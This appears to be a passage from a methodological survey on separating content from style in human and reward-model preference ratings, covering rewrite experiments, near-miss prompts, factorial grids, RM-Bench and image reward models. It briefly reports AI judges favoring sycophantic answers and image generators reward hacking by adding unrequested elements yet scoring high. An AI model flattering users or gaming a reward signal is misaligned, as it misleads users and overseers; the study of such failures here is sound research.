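| Property | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose the version with more of it | Agreement among people |
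|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 80.7% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 85.7% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 74.1% |

People disliked added length and jargon, while the reward models favored length and were nearly neutral about jargon. People and reward models both strongly preferred structured answers. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose between the versions, they chose the sycophantic one about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did.

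The agreement figures overstate how consistent the raters were. They exclude pairs without a clear winner and count a two-to-one vote as 67% agreement, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. For length, the raters were split on about five in six of the remaining pairs. People preferred the shorter version overall, choosing the longer one in only about 30 of 89 pairs (33.7%), but the verdict on any particular pair is unreliable. This affects the paper's other main measure, the share of pairs on which a reward model contradicts the human majority. That share averages 39.4%, and some of those contradictions must come from noise in the human votes. The difference between 60.1% and 33.7% is stronger evidence, because noise doesn't push people toward short answers.

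In a sample of 2,500 ordinary preference pairs from the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any. In the edited pairs, they chose it 20.9% of the time. Jargon may usually appear in answers by writers who know the subject, so people may have chosen those answers for the writers' knowledge, which the edits separate from the jargon. But GPT-4o was told to amplify the jargon, and in one example it turned a remark about healthy blood pressure into "hemodynamic homeostasis". People may dislike that much jargon but not mind the usual amount. Testing two or three strengths of each edit would help distinguish these explanations.

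Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on counterfactual pairs. Their results show that rewriting can isolate a property well enough to measure large differences between people and models. I would trust a small difference much less, because an added fact or a lost hedge in a few pairs could produce it.

### One response under two prompts

Rewriting a response always leaves some doubt about what else changed. Showing the same response under two prompts removes that doubt, because its fluency, length, layout and tone are identical. The quality of the response cancels out, as it does when one gesture video is played with two soundtracks. The ratings can differ only because the response fits one prompt better or because people rate answers to one prompt more generously (the *a* term in the rating formula).

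Rewording a request may change people's ratings even when it isn't meant to change the content. In a very small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated how harmful a helpful answer to a request would be. Rewording two requests in this way moved the ratings by an average of 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, although only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

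A second response solves this. Let *y* be a response written for prompt *x* and *z* one written for prompt *w*, and show each under both prompts. Adding up the advantage that each has under its own prompt gives

[rating(x, y) − rating(w, y)] + [rating(w, z) − rating(x, z)] = (f_xy − f_wy) + (f_wz − f_xz)

This comparison also cancels out differences between the prompts. In the invented bread ratings, each answer scores 3 points higher when paired with the request it was written for, even though the long answer is rated much higher overall.

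RMGAP shows how well this arrangement controls for style. Each item tests the same four responses against four prompts, each tailored to a different response. In one item, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse and formal response suits a request for a legal definition, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompts and always ranked the four responses in the same order would score 50% when choosing between two responses and 25% when choosing among all four, the same as guessing. The best reward model scored 70% and 49%. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which show whether a ranking depends on the wording of the request.

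Raters could score the response under each prompt, preferably with a separate group for each prompt so that nobody sees the response twice. Or each rater could see the response once with both prompts and choose the prompt it answers better. This is quicker, because the rater reads only one long text, and it doesn't require a rating scale. But it reveals the purpose of the study, and it measures whether people can match responses to prompts, which is easier than noticing on their own that a response doesn't address its prompt.

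#### Choosing a near miss

If the other prompt is unrelated, almost anyone will notice the mismatch, as Hosking and colleagues' raters did in over 97% of pairs. When nearly every answer passes, the test can't distinguish a system that answers the exact question from one that only stays on the subject. A rater could also pass by matching a few words, since "proofing basket" alone shows that an answer wasn't meant for a question about income tax.

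A near-miss prompt shares the subject and vocabulary of the original but needs a different answer. One example is "How do I clean dried dough off a proofing basket?" The advice to dust the basket with rice flour sounds relevant, but it doesn't help once dough has dried on.

Zeng and colleagues found such prompts in two ways. The first uses a program that represents the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers, which makes it possible to calculate how similar two prompts are. They took the prompt in the same dataset that was most similar to the original without reaching a set limit. For a request to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, this produced a question about how to calculate the surface area of a cube. A general formula answers that question but doesn't supply the number the original request needs, 96.

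The other way was to have GPT-4 write a different but closely related prompt whose correct answer resembled the original's correct answer on the surface but was wrong for the original prompt. For example, GPT-4 turned a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" into one about "bigger fish to fry". Its prompts were less varied than those from the datasets because it often just replaced a phrase with a related one.

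Prompts can also be too similar. GPT-4 paired a question about why people feel remorse over actions they consider immoral with one about why they feel guilt over behavior they consider unethical. A good answer to either would nearly answer the other. Likewise, bakers call a proofing basket a *banneton*, so a prompt using that word would be a paraphrase rather than a near miss. Raters who see no difference in such cases are right, but their ratings would count as a failure of the system or the rater.

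People therefore need to check the prompts before the main study. Zeng and colleagues discarded or corrected unsuitable items by hand. A researcher could also use prompts at several distances from the original, such as a paraphrase, a near miss and an unrelated prompt. The paraphrase shows how much ratings change when they shouldn't, and the unrelated prompt shows whether raters are paying attention. If raters reliably order the distances, those distances can serve as the levels of fit that a conjoint experiment requires.

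#### Use in published studies

Researchers have mostly used this design to test models. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 items in which changing the context reverses which of two responses is better. One pair consists of essays on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student writing for a nutrition class should prefer the essay with nutritional facts, while the essay about the food industry is better in another context. Existing models did better with the added context but sometimes failed to take full account of it.

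In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model rate the safety of identical health and financial advice with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 when the description was included. The advice may have suited these users badly, but the model may also give lower ratings to any advice for a vulnerable person. That tendency is the *a* term again. Separating it from how well the advice suited the users would require ratings of advice written for them as well.

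*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study with human raters. Raters chose between two models' answers to questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" They saw either the question alone or the question with added details, such as the user having high blood pressure. In one condition, only the raters saw the details, so any change in the votes came from them and not from the answers. The full study collected 2,700 ratings, with three people rating each example in each of three conditions.

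With these answers, the details raised agreement between raters by 3 to 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant for any of the three pairs of models. They didn't change which model ranked higher in any pair, but ties became more common in two of the three. In one of those two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 59% to 46% while ties rose from 4% to 18%. Perhaps raters realized that neither answer addressed the user's situation.

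In the conditions with added details, raters also mentioned style, length and similar properties less often when they explained their choices. However, raters who saw the details first also had to mark whether each answer met each requirement, and that checklist alone could have directed their attention to content.

Malaviya and colleagues came closer still in a smaller part of the study, where people rated how relevant one unchanged answer was to different kinds of user, such as children and seniors. They used these ratings, which covered 75 questions, only to check an automatic judge. No published preference study seems to have taken two closely related prompts, with a response written for each, and had people judge both responses under both prompts. Most of the materials for such a study exist, since Zeng and colleagues' collection contains related prompts and a response written for each.

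## Crossing content with style in one experiment

When Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened an answer and tried to keep everything else the same, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. Researchers can't infer from this result how people would choose between a short correct answer and a long one with a mistake, or how serious a mistake good formatting can make up for. To measure that, they have to vary both content and style in the same experiment.

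The smallest such experiment uses four answers. For the proofing basket, each answer recommends either rice flour, which works, or icing sugar, which doesn't, and is written either as plain text or with neat formatting. The four answers make six pairs. Two pairs differ only in formatting, two only in the advice, and two in both. In one of those last two, the formatted answer is correct, and in the other it is wrong.

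A researcher could try to predict the vote on that last pair from the one-property pairs by subtracting the effect of formatting from the effect of correct advice. This assumes that the two effects add together, as in the additive model of gloss. But formatting might help a wrong answer more than a right one, perhaps because it makes the mistake harder to notice, and a researcher would need the full grid to detect this.

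### Lectures and explanations

Education researchers have run this kind of experiment on lectures. Earlier, an actor introduced as "Doctor Fox" had given an enjoyable talk full of double talk and contradictions, and his listeners rated it favorably. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. He delivered three versions, with 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, each once expressively, with enthusiasm and humor, and once flatly. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it on an 18-item form and took a 26-question test.

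| Delivery | Measure | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Rating | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Flat | Rating | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Expressive | Test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | Test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

Cutting the expressive lecture from 26 content points to 4 lowered its rating by 4.1, which could be chance. The same cut lowered the flat lecture's rating by 14.3, with nearly all of the drop between 26 points and 14. Researchers would have concluded that students notice content if they had used only flat lectures, but that students barely notice it if they had used only expressive ones. The expressive lecture with 4 points scored slightly higher than the flat one with 26, though that difference could also be chance.

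Expressiveness may have been more than polish, because students who saw an expressive lecture answered about 2.4 more test questions correctly than those who saw a flat one. Ware and Williams could not tell whether these students had learned more or had only tried harder on the test. Effort is probably part of the explanation, because the expressive lecture that covered 4 teaching points produced the same average score as the flat lecture that covered 26, and it almost certainly taught fewer of the answers. But if expressiveness also helped students learn, some of its effect on the ratings was justified.

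The effect of expressiveness also depended on whether students had an incentive to learn. Marsh and Ware (1981) reanalyzed two of these experiments in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, sorting the rating items into five groups. When students had an incentive, the condition most like a real class, expressiveness affected only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, and content affected their ratings of his knowledge. Without an incentive, expressiveness outweighed content in all five groups. People paid to compare answers to someone else's question may be more like the students who had no incentive to learn.

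In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues crossed content with style in written explanations. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also mentioned brain research irrelevant to the argument. The neuroscience raised ratings from 81 people without training and from 22 students in a neuroscience course, especially for bad explanations. Among 48 experts, it did not raise ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered ratings of good ones.

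The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, made length a third factor. They padded the explanations without neuroscience and trimmed those with it, so that each kind came in a short and a long version. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones. Neuroscience added 0.23 points and extra length added 0.22, and these two effects were independent. If all three effects are additive, a long, bad explanation with neuroscience should score only about a quarter of a point below a short, good one without it. In a second experiment, people who compared good and bad explanations directly usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

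The 2008 finding that adding neuroscience raises ratings of bad explanations more than good ones has not held up well. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that it raised ratings of both. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, had 430 people rate explanations online and found no interaction between neuroscience and quality. Neuroscience did interact with expertise. It raised ratings from people with less training, and the effect shrank as training increased. Estimating an interaction takes more ratings than estimating a main effect of the same size, so a surprising interaction in a small study deserves some suspicion.

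A grid also needs many different questions. In the classroom part of their study, Väth and colleagues had 887 students rate explanations of a single finding on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience to the good explanation lowered its average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, the opposite of the usual effect. In the online part, which used 18 findings, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

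### Errors and length in chatbot answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) controlled both the content and the style of its chatbot answers, whereas Hosking and colleagues controlled only tone. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words or about 50. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and others contained language mistakes typical of English learners. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The researchers checked every answer and edited those that didn't follow the instructions.

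This produced 12 kinds of answer, and 377 crowdworkers compared every kind with every other. Twenty people whom the paper calls experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
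|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowd raters scored the longer version about 93 points higher on average. Several major errors lowered the score by 66 points in a long answer and 33 in a short one, or about 50 on average, so halving the length lowered it nearly twice as much as adding the errors. Long answers with major errors scored 55 points higher than short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. The experts' ratings reversed this order, and the short correct answer would win about 69% of the time.

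The experts' figures are rough because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so a single rating could easily be off by 60 points. Their average penalty for major errors, about 234 points, is too large to be due to chance, but the 69% is much less certain.

Length is also an imperfect stand-in for style here, since 100 words can hold more advice than 50. This may be why Wu and Aji's raters favored longer answers while Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters avoided them. People may want more than 50 words and still dislike padding. But in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations won more trust even when the answers were no more accurate.

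Wu and Aji also asked the raters to judge accuracy separately. The crowd still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as high as short correct ones (963), so its overall votes had not simply reflected a belief that accuracy matters little. The crowd seems to have missed many of the errors.

Every extra style feature multiplies the size of the grid. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, varied nine features, such as friendliness and complexity, at three levels each, which with three questions gives 3 × 3⁹ = 59,049 possible responses. Instead of seeing them all, each participant adjusted one feature at a time while the others stayed fixed, moving step by step toward a preferred combination. This makes a large grid manageable, but the study had only ten participants. Because it did not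 vary content, it can show which styles people like but not how much accuracy they would give up for them.

### RM-Bench

Reward models can score a full grid inexpensively. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how style can outweigh correctness in these scores, using three one-sentence descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct description and 4.47 to one that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". When the wrong description gained an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, its score rose by 0.19 to 4.66.

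RM-Bench contains about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, math, coding and safety. Each comes with a correct and an incorrect answer, and for the safety prompts "incorrect" means giving harmful help or refusing a harmless request. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals as detailed answers with headings and lists in Markdown, a simple formatting code. It then removed the formatting to make a plain version, and summarized that to make a concise one. The benchmark compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one:

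| Correct answer | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model passes a comparison if it gives the correct answer the higher score. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy cells and the less elaborate style in the Hard cells. A model whose scores didn't depend on style would do equally well in all three groups.

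In 2024 the best reward model averaged 70.1%, with 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where random guessing would score 50%. Newer training data have largely solved this problem for the best models. The top score on Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects benchmark results, is 96%. Because the overall score is the average of Easy, Normal and Hard, that model must score at least 88% on Hard. It belongs to the series described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs for training.

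Many other models still do far worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of models that write out criteria before choosing an answer, and the best scored 75.7%. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on an older public dataset and got 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. When they gave some training pairs more weight than others, the scores became 73.6%, 69.1% and 56.6%. The grid shows that the model relied less on style but was no better at recognizing the correct answer when both answers had the same style. This change isn't visible in the overall score, which only went from 66.9% to 66.4%.

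In the benchmark's general-knowledge part, the concise answers are about a tenth as long as the originals, so they can easily omit the sentence containing the mistake. Liu and colleagues had people check the original answers, but each rewritten version needs a check too. A high score on the benchmark shows resistance only to length and Markdown. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) restyles whole scientific ideas while keeping their content, and finds that writing style still influences language models that judge them.

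### When mistakes are hard to notice

The best model of 2024 got 28.4% of RM-Bench's Hard comparisons right in math and 30.7% in coding, where a wrong answer can look much like a correct one. Style seems to matter more when content is hard to check, but this pattern can also arise if style has the same effect in every domain.

Suppose a correct answer seems 2 units better than an incorrect one when the mistake is obvious and 0.5 units better when it is subtle, and elaborate style is always worth 1 unit. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the share of votes for the correct answer:

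| Mistake | Correct answer has the better style | Same style | Incorrect answer has the better style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| Subtle | 82% | 62% | 38% |

Style changes the vote by 22 percentage points when the mistake is obvious and by 44 when it is subtle. Style is equally appealing in both cases, but a smaller difference in content is easier to outweigh. Researchers who want to know whether people rely more on style when they can't check the content should compare the fitted scores as well as the percentages.

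Wu and Aji's results fit this simpler account. In rating points, the experts rewarded length at least as much as the crowd did (about 154 points against 93), although they had the weakest preference for longer text when Wu and Aji counted choices directly. The two groups differed more on major errors, which the experts penalized more than four times as heavily. On this reading, false answers did well with the crowd mainly because few crowd raters noticed that they were false.

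Väth and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since neuroscience itself appealed less to people with more expertise. But experts differ in more than their ability to check an explanation. A cleaner test would show all raters the same grid and give half of them a reliable source to consult. If style raises ratings less among those with the source, then difficulty in checking makes people rely on style.

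### Style that the request calls for

Style that suits the request is part of appropriateness, but these experiments mostly treat style as something that ought not to matter. Wu and Aji give the example of explaining black holes to an eight-year-old, where a detailed, complicated answer may be accurate but isn't useful.

A researcher can separate the two roles of style by varying what the user asks for. Suppose the baker asks for either a quick tip or a full explanation, and receives either a short answer or a long one. The ratings below, out of ten, are invented.

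| | Short answer | Long answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tip requested | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Full explanation requested | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.5 | |

The long answer averages 2 points more than the short one, and this main effect is a general liking for long answers. Answers of the requested length average 8 and the others average 5, so the interaction, the effect of fit, is 3 points. The two effects combine to give the difference in each row. A long answer gains 2 + 3 = 5 points when the baker wants a full explanation and loses 1 point (2 − 3 = −1) when the baker wants a quick tip.

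Ordinary preference data mix these effects in proportions that depend on what people ask. If 70% of a website's visitors want full explanations, long answers lead by an average of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.2 points. Of those, 2 points reflect a general liking for length. The other 1.2 arise because most visitors wanted a long answer, so a correction that removed all 3.2 would penalize models for giving people what they asked for.

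The main effect also depends on the choice of requests. If the researcher added a request for a one-word answer, the long answer's average would fall. Most people never say how long an answer they want, so raters have to guess and may guess differently. Stating the desired length in the request avoids this but makes the request less natural.

Adding correctness as a third factor gives eight cells. Comparing them would show whether people prefer a wrong answer of the right length to a correct answer of the wrong length, and whether they notice errors less often when an answer is the length they asked for.

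The design still counts anything that pleases raters under every request as surface quality, even if it also helps them. Expressive delivery, for example, may have helped Ware and Williams's students learn. Ware and Williams recommend measuring what students learned alongside their ratings. A chatbot study could likewise have people use the answer, for example by choosing the right flour from a list after reading it. Formatting that raises both the rating and the number of correct choices is useful to readers.

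### Cells that cannot be filled

An experiment that crosses detail with length has only three usable cells out of four, because nobody can write a detailed answer in ten words. Suppose a short vague answer is rated 3, a long vague one 4 and a long detailed one 8. A model that adds the effects of detail and length fits these ratings perfectly and predicts a 7 for the short detailed answer, which can't exist. With only three cells, no data remain to test whether the two effects are additive.

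Researchers can still report the possible comparisons. In this example, extra length adds 1 point when the answer is vague, and detail adds 4 points when the answer is long. RM-Bench allows only this kind of comparison for formatting because it has no concise answers with Markdown. It can measure the effect of Markdown on a reward model's score for long answers, but not for short ones. In this case, though, somebody could write the missing answers.

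A researcher can also move the levels closer together. Six facts about proofing baskets fit into either 80 words or 150, so two or six facts can be crossed with those two lengths. The 150-word answer with two facts then needs filler. Ware and Williams filled their lectures with unrelated stories and circular discussion when they removed teaching points, so students may have marked the lectures down for the filler as well as for the missing content. Weisberg and colleagues trimmed the longer texts as well as padding the shorter ones.

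Language models make it easy to overlook an impossible cell, because a model asked for a rich, detailed answer in ten words will still return an answer, which may be 40 words long or short and vague. Checking that the detailed answers are more detailed on average won't catch this, so researchers need to check each combination separately.

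## Applying the designs to images, video and speech

An image generator can easily produce a beautiful picture of the wrong thing or a crude picture of the right one, whereas some combinations of content and style are impossible in text. Researchers can therefore fill nearly every cell of a grid that crosses visual appeal with faithfulness to the prompt. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) reports that most existing datasets cover only one of these properties or merge them into a single score, and it presents a large dataset that separates them.

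### Appeal and faithfulness in images

Suppose someone asks for a picture of "two round loaves beside a proofing basket". One picture has warm morning light, a rustic table and three loaves. Another has two loaves and a basket under a flat kitchen light. A rater who picks the first may care more about the light than the number of loaves, or may not have noticed the extra loaf.

Some rating forms mix appropriateness with surface quality. *ImageReward* (2023), a dataset and reward model, has an overall question that defines a good image as faithful to the text, high in fidelity and harmless. The top score on its scale for visual errors also requires pictures to be "beautiful".

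In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected more specific judgments of about 18,000 images. Three annotators per image marked the places that looked implausible or contradicted the prompt, clicked the prompt words that the image had missed or misrepresented, and then scored it from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness, aesthetics and overall quality. Marking the mismatches first should tie the faithfulness score to something visible. But the same person gave all four scores on one screen, so a halo effect is possible.

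Larger datasets also score appropriateness and surface quality separately. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people judge 918,315 pairs of images on aesthetics, detail, faithfulness and overall quality. The *Q-Eval-100K* dataset contains 960,000 annotations of visual quality and faithfulness.

Liang and colleagues don't report how strongly their four scores correlate. *AIGCIQA2023* (2023) shows pairs in which one image is better on two of three scores (quality, authenticity and match with the prompt) and much worse on the third. The scores are therefore not interchangeable, though a few chosen examples can't show how often they diverge. Chen, Lin and Mai (2026), in *Bridging Adversarial and Collaborative Learning for AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment*, argue that ratings of quality and faithfulness reinforce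 each other when the prompt contains words about quality, and are otherwise independent or in conflict.

A single correlation could also mislead. In *TIQA* (2026), people rated 1,500 images for overall quality and for how well the generator drew any lettering, and the two ratings correlated at about 0.78. Better generators may do both better, so the researchers also calculated the correlation separately between and within generators. It was nearly perfect between generators and still strong within them. A study of appeal and faithfulness needs to calculate both correlations too.

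### Hiding the prompt

A *one-channel baseline* is a judgment made with part of the material missing. Researchers can hide the prompt from people rating an image, or mute a video, as the gesture researchers did when they measured human-likeness. If ratings made without the prompt predict those made with it, the image's appeal alone could explain much of the result.

Liang and colleagues provide such a baseline, though they included it for another purpose. They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that receives the picture but not the prompt, to predict their annotators' scores. Its predictions correlated with those scores at 0.495 for plausibility, 0.370 for aesthetics, 0.337 for overall quality and only 0.108 for faithfulness. If annotators had judged faithfulness mainly by appeal, the network should have predicted it almost as well as aesthetics. The gap suggests they did not,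 but the network captured only part of what people found attractive, so it may have missed some of the halo. The 0.108 correlation doesn't necessarily reflect a halo either, since crowded scenes are easy to recognize in a picture and probably harder to draw as requested.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well two automatic scorers predicted people's overall preferences. Aesthetic Score, which rates a picture without its prompt, predicted their choices 62.9% of the time, and CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, did so 63.7% of the time. These similar results don't prove that people gave appeal and faithfulness equal weight, because both scorers are crude and they predict the same vote whenever the prettier picture is also the more faithful one. Pairs in which one picture is prettier and the other is more faithful would be more informative.

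A baseline that withholds one channel shows how well someone can judge without it, but not how they use both channels together. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that judged answers to questions about images. The models distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with the image than without it, so they were using it. Yet adding plausible explanations to the same answers made the models accept more of them, both right and wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart didn't clearly change, which suggests that the explanations mostly lowered their threshold for acceptance. A baseline without the image would not have revealed this bias.

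### Attractive but unfaithful pictures

The clearest test of image reward models comes from *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each to request something conventionally unappealing, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a negative emotion. Image generators made a picture from each version, and the researchers gave reward models both pictures with the rewritten prompt. The same language model separately judged which picture followed that prompt better, and its judgments agreed well with human checks (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

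| Scoring model | Trained on human preferences | Chose the more faithful picture |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

BLIP-L and CLIP-L only measure whether a picture matches a text, and several of the reward models started from such models. The success of BLIP-L and CLIP-L shows that the prompts weren't too hard to understand. Training on preferences seems to have made the reward models give more weight to appeal, enough in HPSv3's case that it chose the wrong picture most of the time.

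HPSv3 may still respond to the prompt. In the rating formula, which picture scores higher depends on the difference in appeal (*b*) plus the difference in fit (*f*), so HPSv3 could give the more faithful picture a higher score for fit every time and still score the other one higher overall. The more faithful picture was nearly always the unconventional one, so a model that scored only appeal would have had an accuracy close to 0%, not 50%. Guo and colleagues scored both pictures under both prompts, so adding up each picture's advantage under its own prompt would isolate the fit.

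In a narrower test, they generated pictures of happy faces and had an image editor make the faces sad, angry or fearful, aiming to change nothing else. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching face in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. However, only the negative faces had been through the editor, so HPSv3 may have penalized traces of editing as well as the emotion. Editing the faces back to happy, as RATE does with text, would remove that difference.

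People in this study only checked which picture followed the prompt. They didn't say which they preferred, so the results don't show whether voters would make the same mistake as HPSv3.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 participants rank sets of four faces. All the faces were described as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Both groups tended to rank the real photograph with the face they found more attractive above the other real photograph, though the tendency was weaker in the group ranking by fidelity.

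Using real photographs avoids most differences in realism, but Mannering and colleagues assumed that the photographs were equally good and didn't edit them to make sure. Participants also rated attractiveness themselves, so a flattering photograph could have raised both judgments. In simulated leaderboards, attractive AI faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 points, equivalent to winning 67% of votes. When the real faces were more attractive, by a much smaller margin, they led by 12 points.

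The same researchers used HPSv2.1 to guide image generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For one generator, PixArt-α, the guidance raised the faces' predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward score also rose, even though the pictures contradicted the prompt.

Other researchers report similar failures in generators trained on reward scores. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that sometimes added unrequested people. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained with HPSv3 was given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person and still received a high score.

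Training on such scores doesn't always reduce faithfulness, though. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on HPS. Its aesthetic scores rose, while its scores for drawing the right objects in the right arrangement fell. But on a separate benchmark, WISE, its score for consistency with the prompt rose from 0.242 to 0.296, and its aesthetic score rose much more, from 0.379 to 0.612. Training on HPS may therefore favor appeal without reducing faithfulness on every kind of prompt.

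### One picture, two captions

Showing one picture with two captions keeps the picture's appeal from affecting the comparison, just as playing two soundtracks over one gesture video does for the video's appeal. As with text prompts, the second caption should almost match. When Guo and colleagues gave BLIP about 10,000 paintings with matching captions, its average score was 0.996, and shuffling the captions lowered it to 0.086. Shuffled captions are so easy to detect that this test can't show whether a judge notices a small error, such as a third loaf.

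A near-miss caption changes one detail:

| Changed detail | Original caption | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Two loaves beside a basket | Two loaves beside a bowl |
| Count | Two loaves beside a basket | Three loaves beside a basket |
| Relation | Two loaves beside a basket | Two loaves inside a basket |

Raters see the picture with both captions and choose the more accurate one. Alternatively, separate groups each see one caption and answer a yes-or-no question. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) used a suitable one: "Does the image present all the details described in the text correctly?" Raters who answered no had to describe the main mismatch. Agreement between raters was good, at 0.722 on a scale where 0 is chance.

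A rater may vote for the near miss by mistake, or because the generator got the other picture wrong, for example by drawing three loaves when the prompt said two. In the second case, the rater is right. Researchers studying generators can simply count the votes, but those studying raters first need someone to check what each picture contains.

Raters may also choose the caption that describes the more ordinary scene. They would choose "a baker holding a loaf" over "a loaf holding a baker" even without seeing the picture. Researchers can measure this bias by hiding the picture and asking raters which caption is more likely. They can balance it by making a picture for each caption and showing each picture with both captions, so that the ordinary caption is correct half the time.

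The design doesn't measure how much appeal sways an ordinary vote, because it removes appeal. To measure this effect, researchers could make a plain and an attractive version of each picture and have separate groups rate each version's faithfulness to each caption. If the attractive version's ratings are higher by as much under the wrong caption as under the right one, raters are giving it credit for its looks. Blurring is a poor way to make the plain version, since raters might no longer be able to count the loaves.

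### Giving reasons for a choice of video

Video evaluations usually compare two videos made from the same prompt. In *Emu Video*, Girdhar, Singh and colleagues (2023) had people choose the better of two videos for quality and, separately, for faithfulness. Raters had to tick at least one reason for each choice, a method the paper calls JUICE, for "justify your choice". The reasons for quality were sharpness, smooth motion, recognizable objects or scenes, consistency between frames, and amount of motion. The only reasons offered for faithfulness were that the video matched the text better spatially or over time. Raters saw examples of each reason beforehand.

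Five people judged each pair. In a comparison with an older generator, Make-A-Video, requiring reasons raised agreement from almost exactly chance (0.004) to 0.31. More detailed answer options can also raise agreement. In a pilot for *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), they raised agreement about faithfulness from 0.07 to 0.26.

Raters can agree, however, without separating quality from faithfulness. Five people who all like sharp pictures will agree with one another, and a rater can choose the sharper video first and then tick "spatial" as the reason. Girdhar and colleagues provide better evidence from changes to their own generator. With a corrected method of adding noise during training, the generator won 96.8% of comparisons on quality and 88.3% on faithfulness. With further training on selected clips with a lot of motion, it won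 65.1% on quality and 79.6% on faithfulness. A pure halo effect would not produce a higher win rate on quality for one change and on faithfulness for the other, so raters must have separated the two to some extent.

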